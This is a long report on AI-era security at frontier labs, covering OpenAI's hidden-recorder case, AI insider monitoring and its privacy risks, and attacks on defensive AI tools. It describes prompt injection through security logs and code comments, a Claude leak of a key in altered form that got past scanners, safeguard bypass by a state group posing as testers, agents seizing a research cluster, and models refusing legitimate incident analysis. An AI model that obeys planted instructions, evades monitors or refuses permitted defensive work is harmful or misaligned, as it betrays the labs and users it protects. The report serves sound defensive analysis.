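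The delay is a more serious problem for a lab worried about theft. The records of the January incident existed for months before anyone asked the right question about them. A thief with six months could have copied a model many times. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the test logs in real time and checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Searching for internet access is also easier than searching for a disloyal employee. An investigator can check whether a transcript contains a connection to an outside address, but company records may not show whether a researcher opened a file out of curiosity or to sell it.

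### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room that its executives use. Cross (2026), in *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats*, credits the company's AI models with finding it, but a few lines later credits a routine sweep by a specialist security team. The second account is better supported, because OpenAI told Fortune that its technical surveillance countermeasures team, which looks for hidden bugs, found the device while sweeping the room, according to Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*.

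In a statement carried by ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said that after the device was found, it used its models to understand the device and where it had come from, and identified an employee who had planted it a few days earlier. The company hasn't explained how the models did this. Its security cameras had also recorded the employee near the room about half a dozen times in September, so human investigators might have reached the same suspect more slowly.

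The FBI arrested the employee, an engineer from Saudi Arabia, on 9 October. The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. No court has convicted the engineer. The table gives the main events as prosecutors and OpenAI describe them. Most of its details come from the criminal complaint, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

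| Date in 2026 | Alleged or reported event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout September | Somebody recorded dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI | Audio files on the engineer's personal computer |
| 24–30 September | The engineer asked a chatbot about building a recorder and encrypting its contents | Chat history on a spouse's account |
| About 28 September | The engineer planted the device | Cameras outside the room, which had none inside |
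| 30 September | OpenAI found the device | A physical search |
| 5 October | The engineer came back and looked behind the television | A camera that OpenAI had since put in the room |

Very little of this evidence was in company records that an AI monitor could have searched in time. The most promising clue isn't in the table. According to the complaint, the engineer used a productivity tool, presumably OpenAI's own, to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. New employees and assistants ask such questions for ordinary reasons. The questions might have justified a closer look when combined with the engineer's repeated visits to a room they had no authority to enter, but only if the monitor could also track staff movements.

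Later allegations suggest that more happened before the sweep. A court filing quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026) describes the audio files in the first row. If prosecutors are right about them, the recording had continued for weeks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports that prosecutors also accuse the engineer of uploading files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographing confidential ones. A monitor could flag an upload from a company laptop, but when someone photographs a screen, the network records only that somebody opened the file.

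Identifying a suspect also didn't immediately secure the building. Forlini calls the 5 October visit a sign of a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI says it restricted the engineer's access and put them on leave at some point before the arrest. It says it coordinated the dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. It has found no sign that the engineer improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

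On 24 November a judge agreed to release the engineer on a $1 million bond. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't over. They also say the Saudi government booked the engineer's family one-way flights home, leaving three days after the arrest. But the judge said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

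### Privacy, wrongful suspicion and dissent

Even if the charge is proved, the case shows that proof someone planted a recorder can be far from proof that they are a foreign spy. A monitor that works from logs will usually have evidence only of actions like planting the recorder. People who read its report may still conclude that the employee is a spy, especially if the report is fluent and the employee comes from a country they already distrust.

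Mistakes will be common if a lab watches everyone all the time. If a monitor wrongly flags one employee in 1,000 each week, a company with 5,000 staff will investigate about 260 innocent people a year. A harmless transcript in Anthropic's scan used some computing time, but an employee under investigation might lose a promotion or access to a project, or face an FBI interview.

An AI that watches insiders will wrongly flag some employees more often than others. Working at night, travelling abroad and sending money overseas can look suspicious, and all are more common among employees with families in other countries. A lab could reduce this bias by hiding names and nationalities from the first human reviewer and having the model give the best innocent explanation alongside the suspicious one. The lab should also let the employee respond before it does anything it can't easily reverse.

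The effect on privacy depends on the design. An AI that reads a million commands and shows a person only ten of them could be less intrusive than a human security team reading a random thousand. But Anthropic wants records as well as alarms, and records can be searched later for other purposes. A manager given access for a security investigation could later look for employees who are seeking other jobs or complaining about their pay. Logging every search and letting staff representatives inspect the log would make such misuse harder to hide.

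The hardest problem is that a whistleblower's actions can look the same as a thief's. Suppose a researcher thinks the company has misled a regulator about a safety test. The researcher opens files from another team's project, saves copies and contacts somebody outside the company. A good monitor should flag all three steps. If the alert goes to the managers the researcher is about to report, they could use the security system to stop the complaint.

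A lab could also suspect employees who criticize it but never leak anything. Foreign recruiters may approach employees who think AI is advancing too fast, which would give the lab a plausible security reason to watch those employees more closely than others. They are also the most likely to object to an unsafe release.

Using AI to monitor staff could make a lab less secure as well as less pleasant to work in. Labs need people to write down their worries about security, including half-formed ones that embarrass a colleague. If staff expect an AI to read and score everything they write, some will move those conversations to private phones, and the central records will be less useful without them.

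A lab can limit the damage by monitoring what people do with weights, credentials and network settings, not their opinions. It can also keep the monitor away from messages to regulators, lawyers and the board. A spy could use such an unmonitored channel to leak secrets. If the channel carried only short text messages, it would be far too small to send a set of weights, but a training method would still fit, so the lab would accept some extra risk in exchange for honest reporting.

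### Who watches senior staff

With human monitors, each new reviewer is another person to bribe. Shlegeris's policies partly solve this old problem because AI monitoring needs far fewer reviewers, but the people who control the AI become more important. Somebody writes the monitor's instructions, decides which accounts it covers and receives its alerts. That person could exempt their own account or tell the system to ignore a certain server.

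Ordinary controls would help, such as requiring two people from different departments to approve any change to the monitor's instructions, and keeping a copy of the logs where no administrator can delete it. Alerts about executives or the security team should go to someone who doesn't report to them, such as a board committee. Otherwise, the monitor would be weakest against the people with the widest access.

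All full-time Anthropic employees can read the unredacted version of the company's roadmap, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Staff can see how the company intends to watch them and object if they think it goes too far. A malicious employee can read the same plans, so the company is giving up some secrecy in return for its employees' trust.

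AI can also check what senior staff tell the public. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to its code, documents and internal Slack messages, and asked whether a draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or hid too much of what the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes. Claude judged the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident instead of describing it in general terms, and Anthropic published the criticisms.

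A human auditor would have needed weeks to read that much material, and few companies would have allowed it. But the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, as Claude's review acknowledged. Anthropic's management also chose the question, gave the model access to the records and could have kept the answer private. The board or an outside auditor would need the power to run the same review without management's permission, preferably with a model from another company.

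## How defensive AI tools can themselves be attacked

The AI that guards a lab is itself worth attacking. It has to read text that attackers can write, such as strangers' code, incoming email and the names people type when they try to log in. It often has wide access, because a monitor that covers only one system will miss an attack that crosses several. People also act on its verdicts, so an intruder who can change a verdict may not need to hide from anyone else. The model may also misbehave without an attacker. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that AI models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions.

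### Instructions hidden in logs and code

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the data it analyzes as one stream of text. Security logs are especially exposed because they record whatever an outsider sends, so an attacker can put a message for the model in the same request that carries the attack.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often a message planted in a log entry misleads the AI model reading it. They gave invented log entries to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and had it label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. In each test they added a message to 120 malicious entries, trying four kinds of message against four levels of defence. The message succeeded if the model called the entry harmless, left the malicious activity out of its summary or advised doing nothing.

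Messages containing only an order to ignore the model's instructions never produced a false label, but messages written to look like they came from the security team produced one 68% of the time against an undefended model. For summaries, the most effective messages copied the log's formatting so that a false verdict looked like part of the system's output, and 96% of them succeeded. The table shows the success rate of the most effective kind of message in each case.

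| Defence | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marking log fields as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking, plus a fixed list of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The fixed list of answers was the strongest defence on average, cutting the success rate across all kinds of message from 26.6% to 11.8%. This average makes the defences look better than they are, because it includes one kind of message that never worked and another that rarely did, and a real attacker would choose one that worked. For labelling, the best attack against the fixed list succeeded about twice as often as the best attack against marking alone.

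A theft usually sets off several alerts, but an attacker who sends the same message to the same model each time will tend to suppress all of them or none. If each attempt had an independent 33% chance of success, the chance of suppressing five alerts would be about 0.4%. Because the attempts tend to succeed or fail together, the chance could be much closer to 33%.

Newer models probably resist these tricks better, but real attackers would adjust their messages after a failure, which the simulated ones could not do. Results of this kind go out of date quickly, so a lab has to test the model it actually uses. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulation from earlier research, and it predicted that direct orders would fool an undefended model 92% of the time, when the true figure was zero.

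Malware authors have also tried giving AI tools direct orders. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* describes a sample from June 2025 with a message telling any AI that examined it to report it as clean. The security company Check Point tested two models on the sample, and both ignored the message.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, helped by two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, disclosed a method of attacking AI tools that work on code. It hides instructions in comments on a software project. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the method worked on three companies' tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review.

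Microsoft (2026) found a related weakness in another Anthropic tool, which runs Claude automatically when somebody comments on a GitHub project or proposes a change to its code. Claude ran commands in an isolated environment without the project's secrets, but its function for reading files worked outside that environment. Instructions in a comment could therefore lead Claude to open a file containing the project's Anthropic key. In Microsoft's test, Claude then printed the key in a slightly altered form, which got past both Claude's training against revealing credentials and GitHub's scanner for leaked ones. Microsoft reported the weakness on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it six days later by blocking access to such files.

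A thief with that key could run Claude at the project's expense but could not copy any weights. A review agent inside a lab might hold more valuable credentials.

### Attacks on the software around the model

An attacker may be able to compromise an AI tool through the ordinary software it runs, without deceiving the model. CodeRabbit is an AI code reviewer that, according to its website, covers a million repositories (a repository is a project's store of code). It also runs dozens of ordinary code-checking programs. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes submitting a code change with a settings file that made one of these programs run Amiet's code on CodeRabbit's server. The server held a key that gave read and write access to customers' repositories, including private ones, and to CodeRabbit's private repositories, because the company used the product on its own code.

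According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), that checking program was the only service running outside the company's isolated environment. CodeRabbit disabled it within an hour of the report, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and installed a permanent fix within 12 hours. It found no evidence that anyone else had got in.

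Another AI reviewer, Qodo Merge, took much longer to repair. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes how a comment could change the tool's settings and make it send its access token to an outsider. Qodo banned a list of settings from comments, but Amiet got around the list, and did so again after Qodo extended it. The paid version then leaked a key with full administrator rights over Qodo's Amazon cloud account. Both workarounds and this leak relied on a feature that interpreted certain settings as commands, which Qodo eventually switched off. A few months later, Amiet got into the server by a different route and found the same key, which Qodo had not replaced.

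Qodo had fixed all of these flaws by October 2025. The company said in *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* that it had found no indication that anyone had exploited the vulnerability. Each of the first two patches stopped the attack Amiet had reported but not a slightly different one, which shows the limits of the regression tests that Brockman recommends.

The flaws that exposed these keys would have existed even if nobody could manipulate the language model. Frontier labs can build their own reviewers, but those also depend on ordinary programs that process untrusted code. Anthropic, for example, runs conventional scanners alongside its review agents.

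### Compromised scanners

A lab can also install a security tool that already contains malware. The best-documented case involves Trivy, a widely used open-source scanner that is not itself an AI tool. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP inserted malicious code into it. Trivy's team removed the code the same day, but Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* reports that the group had already gained access to many users' systems. On 23 March the same kind of attack hit scanning tools from the security company Checkmarx. The next day it hit LiteLLM, a library that connects software to different companies' AI models. LiteLLM used Trivy to scan its own code.

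The European Commission was one victim. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, says the attackers used the Trivy compromise to obtain a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March. The first alerts came five days later. Data from at least 29 other EU bodies may have been affected.

*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists Mercor, the AI training company, as the campaign's first confirmed victim. Information that hackers took from Mercor later helped a group of outsiders guess where to find Claude Mythos Preview. If that information came from the same breach, a compromised security scanner contributed to the unauthorised use of Anthropic's most restricted product. LiteLLM resumed releases only after the security firm Mandiant audited it.

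Waiting a few days before installing new versions would probably have kept out the malicious Checkmarx code, which its maker removed within about three hours. But a scanner that isn't updated quickly may not recognise new threats. A lab can let the scanner download new threat descriptions immediately while delaying updates to the program itself. It can also run the scanner on a machine that holds no cloud keys, so that a malicious version has little to steal.

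Prompt injection can be the first step in a supply-chain attack. In February 2026 an unidentified party published an unauthorised release of Cline, an AI coding tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security researcher Adnan Khan had found a way to steal the project's authentication tokens by manipulating the AI that sorted its incoming bug reports. The release installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers but did not start it, so one security researcher judged the impact low, but someone with the same access could have delivered malware instead.

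### The monitor's own keys and records

An intruder who steals a monitor's credentials may be able to see what the security team sees, and perhaps switch off some of its alarms. OpenAI's agents read such credentials when they took over a research cluster in July 2026. A lab should keep a monitor's credentials out of the systems being monitored, and send an alarm through a separate channel if the monitor stops reporting.

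The monitor's records are also valuable. They may contain research secrets, as Anthropic's planned central archive would, and records of an attack can contain stolen passwords and keys. An investigator who sends those records to an outside AI service may pass on the credentials too. Hugging Face analysed the July break-in on its own machines, and lists as a second benefit that neither the attackers' data nor the credentials it referenced left the company. A lab that uses its own model gets the same benefit if it stores the investigation's transcripts at least as securely as the evidence.

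### Floods and overreactions

An attacker can try to bury a real alert under thousands of false ones. A lab can afford to have an AI read them all, since reading a million decoys would cost about $10,000, the same as reading the million commands from engineers in the previous section. The people who investigate the alerts the AI passes on are easier to overwhelm, because if it passes on only one in 1,000 of those decoys, they have 1,000 extra alarms to investigate.

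The July attackers mixed decoy activity into more than 17,000 recorded actions, and Hugging Face used AI afterwards to separate it from the real damage. It is less clear how well the company's AI worked during the attack. In its first statement, the company credited the AI with connecting the signals that revealed the break-in. But noze, summarising a later timeline, says that the alerts did not rise in severity as they should have and that the signals were never put together while the attack was running. The decoys may not have caused these failures, but the episode is weaker evidence for AI triage than the first statement suggested.

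Large floods of decoys can also expose the attacker. Tech Trenches reports that Cloudflare's threat researchers used 18,400 requests to test seven models with misleading comments. Small amounts of deception worked, but beyond about 1,000 comments, some models' detection returned towards its normal level because the repetition was suspicious. A patient attacker would therefore use a few well-chosen decoys. Grouping similar alerts, the obvious remedy for a flood, would help less against those.

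Some attackers may want the defensive AI to overreact. Tech Trenches describes OpenSec, a February 2026 experiment that had four frontier models respond to simulated incidents that included prompt injection. GPT-5.2 acted to contain the threat in every episode, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5% of episodes, with a false-positive rate of 45%. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but also acted against harmless things.

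A false alarm could harm a lab as much as a missed one. An attacker who wants to delay a rival's research by two weeks might not have to damage the training cluster if fake evidence of an attack can cause the lab's own AI to shut the cluster down.

### Blind spots that copies share

A mistake Claude makes when writing code can get past a second copy of Claude reviewing that code, and a third copy monitoring the logs may not notice when an intruder exploits the flaw.

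Suppose one AI model works both as a reviewer that misses 10% of flaws and as a monitor that misses 20% of attacks that use them. If the misses are independent, 2% of flaws get past both. But suppose the model can't recognise 5% of flaws in either job. If the overall miss rates stay the same and the other misses are independent, about 6% get past both. Adding more copies of the model could never bring the figure below 5%.

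Anthropic has not published how often Claude misses its own mistakes, and known incidents are weak evidence at best. CodeRabbit's maker used the product to review its own code and still left one program outside the isolated environment, though a reviewer might not have seen that setting in the code. Anthropic uses Claude to write and review most of its code, and it shipped the file-reading gap that Microsoft found, but we don't know whether Claude wrote or reviewed that part.

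Microsoft's researchers first let a frontier model attack the tool without seeing its source code, and after an hour it had found nothing they could use. They found the gap after giving the model the code, directing its search and testing variations on what it found. A model may therefore find flaws with a person's guidance that it would miss alone, so a lab should keep some human reviewers even if they find fewer flaws per hour than the AI.

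Using another company's model as the second reviewer should also help, but perhaps less than a lab hopes. Guan's method worked on three companies' tools. Anthropic has also observed that different models can increasingly find the same bugs, so they may well miss the same ones too.

### When the model refuses to help

A defensive model can also fail by refusing the work. Hugging Face confirms that commercial models refused to analyse its logs in July because the logs were full of real attack commands, and that it used GLM 5.2 instead. Its first statement didn't name the providers, but according to noze, the later timeline identified the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable. OpenAI says Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open-source models when the two companies' teams made contact.

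The delay could have been dangerous, because a company has no particular reason to cancel a credential until it knows the credential has leaked. Tech Trenches reports that the work with GLM 5.2 recovered roughly four times as many leaked secrets as the first automated scan.

Refusals of this kind were already common in older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional hackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that left out the useful details as refusals. The refusal rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for making systems harder to attack, but zero for analysing logs.

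Models refused 21.8% of requests that explained the work was authorised, against 11.6% of those that didn't. The explanations probably caused some of the extra refusals, because the rate fell to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed them from the same requests. Attackers often falsely claim authorisation, and the models may have learned to associate such claims with attacks. Some of the difference could also arise because people explain themselves when a request sounds dangerous.

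A person can rephrase a request that a model refuses, but an automated agent may stop. If each step of a five-step investigation has an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, the agent will encounter at least one refusal about 48% of the time.

The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be stricter. SC Media quotes a security practitioner who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models' guardrails increasingly block legitimate analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable hacking models to approved defenders, but a company that applies during a break-in may have to wait.

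A frontier lab should have much less trouble because it can lower its own guardrails, as OpenAI did for the hacking test that led to the July incident. It can quickly switch off a filter that sits outside the model, but avoiding refusals that come from training requires a different version of the model. The lab has to have that version ready and give its security team permission to use it at any hour.

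The team also needs a model that the intruder can't have tampered with. If the attack has reached the lab's inference servers, the team needs a clean copy stored elsewhere, but that copy is another set of weights that could be stolen. An open-weight model makes a good reserve because nobody gains anything by stealing it.

Removing refusals also makes a model easier to misuse. Claude's tendency to withhold credentials was one of the barriers that Microsoft's injection had to get past. A lab should therefore give an unrestricted model fewer permissions than an ordinary one. The lab's suppliers may not have an unrestricted model, so they could still face the problem that Hugging Face had.

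### How well the precautions hold up

The usual first precaution is least privilege, which means giving each tool only the access its job requires. Microsoft recommends a version for AI agents called the Rule of Two. An agent should never be able to do all three of these things: read untrusted material, reach secrets or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. CodeRabbit could do all three. If its key had allowed it only to read code and post comments, a thief could still have used the key to copy private code, but not to plant malware in a million repositories.

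The rule is hard to apply to alert triage. A triage agent has to read text that attackers wrote, and it needs confidential records to tell whether an alert is serious. Under the rule, it then can't take any action, not even ending a suspicious login session.

A lab can avoid this by separating the model that reads from the one that acts. The first reads the raw alert and gives a verdict of "harmless", "unclear" or "dangerous". The second decides how to respond to that verdict without seeing the attacker's text. With three options, each verdict carries at most about 1.6 bits, so an attacker who controlled the first model would need at least 162 alerts to leak a 256-bit key, and would also have to see the verdicts.

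Separating the two models protects the lab's secrets better than it protects the accuracy of the first model's verdicts. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, a model restricted to a fixed list of answers still chose the wrong label in up to 33% of attacks. The second model would then act on a false verdict, or fail to act on a real attack. Separation also fails if the models can send each other ordinary messages, as when one of Anthropic's agents, which could not change code, asked another to release a fix.

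Human approval for major steps limits the damage from a false verdict if the person sees more than the model's summary. Summaries were the easiest target in the experiment. Most of the false ones left out the attack or played it down without calling the entry harmless, so a person who read only the summary would have had little reason to object. Pandey and Bhujang suggest making the model cite the log fields that support a harmless verdict so a reviewer can check the original evidence.

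Human approval is also slow, and the July agents did extensive damage in the hours before OpenAI shut them down. OpenAI avoids some of the delay by letting AI trigger limited responses while people make the most serious decisions. But even small steps, such as suspending one account, need an hourly limit, or an attacker could provoke the AI into suspending the accounts of the whole security team.

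A lab can also keep its defensive AI from seeing text the attacker chose. Shlegeris, who called jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its rules) a crucial problem in the Redwood Research essay, gives the example of an AI investigating odd network connections. The AI may not need to see anything the suspicious program wrote, because the time, destination and amount of data for each connection could be enough.

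Giving a defensive model only measurements, and no text an attacker could have written, works well for detecting weight theft, because the main sign is a large transfer and the lab's own equipment measures its size. It doesn't work for code review, where the model has to judge the attacker's text. Many attacks on websites can also be recognised only from what the attacker typed. Some details that look like measurements are unsafe too, since an intruder may be able to choose the name of a file or a machine.

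Shlegeris also argues that an insider can't practise, because a failed attempt may expose them before they find a trick that works. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of fooling the monitor and a 50% chance of exposing the insider, who otherwise tries again. The insider then has only about a 2% chance of succeeding before being caught.

The figure depends on the lab noticing failed attempts. If a failure looks like a harmless mistake, and each attempt has only a 1% chance of exposing the spy, the spy eventually succeeds half the time. A lab should therefore treat text that tries to instruct its monitor as a serious alarm, whether or not the text worked.

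The argument is much weaker against outsiders. The lab can't fire an anonymous person who puts messages in its logs, and that person can send another the next day. Attackers also seem to be practising already. Microsoft found hidden instructions in a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where an AI bot handled requests from the public. The instructions got the bot to prepare a change that would have stolen visitors' login sessions if somebody had published it. Microsoft believes the attacker was testing messages on the copy to see which ones worked before trying them on a real target.

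Spies can practise as well, as Shlegeris acknowledges, by studying public models at home or having colleagues in an intelligence service do it for them. If practice raised the chance of fooling the monitor from 1% to 40% per attempt, and the chance of exposure stayed at 50%, the spy in the example would succeed about 44% of the time instead of 2%. Practice is easier when the monitor runs on the same model the lab sells and staff can read its instructions, and a thief with stolen weights could test attacks offline without limit. A lab can make practice less useful by training its monitor differently from its public models, keeping the monitor's instructions secret from most staff and changing them often.

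## How long a lab's lead over attackers' models lasts

After a lab trains a new model, there is a period when nobody outside the lab has a model as good. How much this lead helps depends on whether the lab can fix its security weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model.

### Lead time and repair time

Suppose a new model can find flaws that earlier models missed. The lab needs T months to find those flaws in its own systems, fix them and install the fixes everywhere. Attackers get a comparable model L months after the lab does. If T is larger than L, attackers can use their model against the remaining flaws for T − L months. Otherwise, the exposure is zero. The table applies this to three invented cases.

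| What the lab has to fix | Repair time (T) | Exposure if L is 4 months | If L is 7 months | If L is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web service that the lab runs | 10 days | None | None | None |
| An open-source package that a volunteer maintains | 6 months | 2 months | None | None |
| Hardware that the lab has to replace | 3 years | 32 months | 29 months | 24 months |

The length of the lead determines the outcome only for the package. The lab would repair the web service in time even with a two-week lead. The hardware would leave the lab exposed for at least two years in every case, so the lab needs to protect itself there in another way, such as by isolating the affected machines.

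Cutting repair time by a month helps as much as adding a month to the lead. The lab has more control over repair time, because the lead depends largely on what other developers publish.

A lab also needs time to fix the flaws its model finds. If the model finds 10,000 flaws and engineers fix 500 a week, the work takes 20 weeks. With a lead of four months, about 1,300 flaws are still open when attackers catch up, and attackers may need only one. Fixing the most dangerous flaws first would help, but the lab would need better severity ratings than Claude's, which put nearly every flaw at the top.

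Mosk cites research on software flaws discovered after attackers had begun exploiting them. These stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days but a mean of 34, so a small number must have taken months to fix, even though the software's makers had good reason to hurry.

For public software, the lead can end before attackers' models catch up, because a published fix shows where the flaw is. Mozilla publishes the code for some Firefox fixes before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model identified the flaws and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases. For about $1,000 of computing, it could produce a web page that read a visitor's files and stole saved passwords as soon as the page loaded.

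Attackers can't learn about flaws in a lab's private code from its fixes, because outsiders never see them. But the lab's employees also use public software such as browsers, and a stolen login may be all an attacker needs. For public software, the time a lab has to protect itself is limited by the publication of each fix as well as by the release of the next open-weight model.

### When attackers catch up

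The lead ends as soon as attackers get past the safeguards on a public version of the model, someone publishes an equally good open-weight model, or someone steals the weights.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign, detected by Anthropic in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group got past Claude's safeguards by passing the work off as defensive security testing. The group used Claude for an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work of attacking about 30 organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The group didn't have to wait for an open-weight model, but using Claude allowed Anthropic to discover what it was doing.

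Labs now delay public release of their best hacking models, and in spring 2026 this gave them a substantial lead. Mosk reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, well ahead of the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The test, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack when given 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code.

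CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ChinaTechNews reports Z.ai's result for GLM-5.3 in *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

| Model | Who could use it | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations, from April 2026 | 57.2 |
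| GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, from June 2026 | 21.4 or 24, in different reports |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, with weights due in late July 2026 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, from late August 2026 | 54.4 |

GLM-5.3 scored within three points of Mythos Preview less than five months after Project Glasswing began. The two scores for GLM-5.2 differ by nearly three points, so the remaining gap on this test is weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

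Anthropic agrees that attackers have caught up with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has argued for restricting models like these, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, though it also has a reason not to concede that a free model has matched one of its own.

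Other estimates put the usual lag at between four and eight months:

- Brockman's estimate in August was "only a few months".
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.
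- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives that estimate for GLM-5.3 using an index from the research group Epoch AI.
- Irregular, the security-testing company, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks with many stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it completed three, a record for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months.

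The gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 on AISI's tests. The autumn estimates for GLM-5.3 are no shorter, but they come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is still narrowing.

Open-weight models seem closest to the frontier on small, separate tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on these tasks but nearly seven months behind on AISI's 32-step simulated attack. GLM-5.3 shows a similar pattern. It scored high on exploiting a known flaw but completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios. A lab should therefore expect a shorter lead on software flaws than on whole intrusions.

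A lab may also have a longer lead on private code than on public code. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. The model had memorised some of the original code, which contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It couldn't rely on memory in this way to find flaws in private code it had never seen.

### What a few months are worth

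AI has improved so fast that a model a few months behind can be much less capable. AISI measures models by the longest tasks they can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a lab's model could handle tasks 1.8 times as long as those a model four months behind could handle, and 3.3 times as long if the other model were eight months behind.

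Progress can also be sudden. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than the 32-step one and no planted route for an attacker. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching.

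Even so, a lab that uses such a model on its own network can probably find attack paths that no open-weight model can find yet. If an open-weight model later makes the same jump, attackers will gain all of that ability at once, so the lab can't count on a gradual warning.

These estimates probably understate a lab's lead over ordinary criminals because they start from a model's release. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before its announcement, and Anthropic must have had it for longer. Labs never release some of their models, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and outsiders can't measure the lead those models give.

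The estimates may overstate a lab's lead over state attackers. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai worked with Chinese universities and security companies to find 2,436 flaws with it in 269 major software projects, including Windows, Android and macOS. A Chinese intelligence agency with access to the model or its findings would have caught up sooner than a criminal who had to wait for the release.

### Code, documents and computing power

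A lab keeps some advantages after attackers have an equally good model, such as access to its own source code and internal documents. Microsoft's researchers had to give their model the source code before they found the gap in Anthropic's GitHub tool, and internal documents help a model recognise a missing permission check. Neither advantage applies to open-source software, which attackers can read as easily as the lab can, and the lab could lose either one if somebody leaked the files.

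Labs also have enormous computing power, which they can use to let a model work longer or try more often. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* found that GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. When the researchers repeated its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens each, this task length rose to 10.5 hours. The study estimates that task length has doubled every 5.7 months in recent models, so the gain was equivalent to about ten months of progress. Some of the gain must have come from the second try itself, which also uses computing power.

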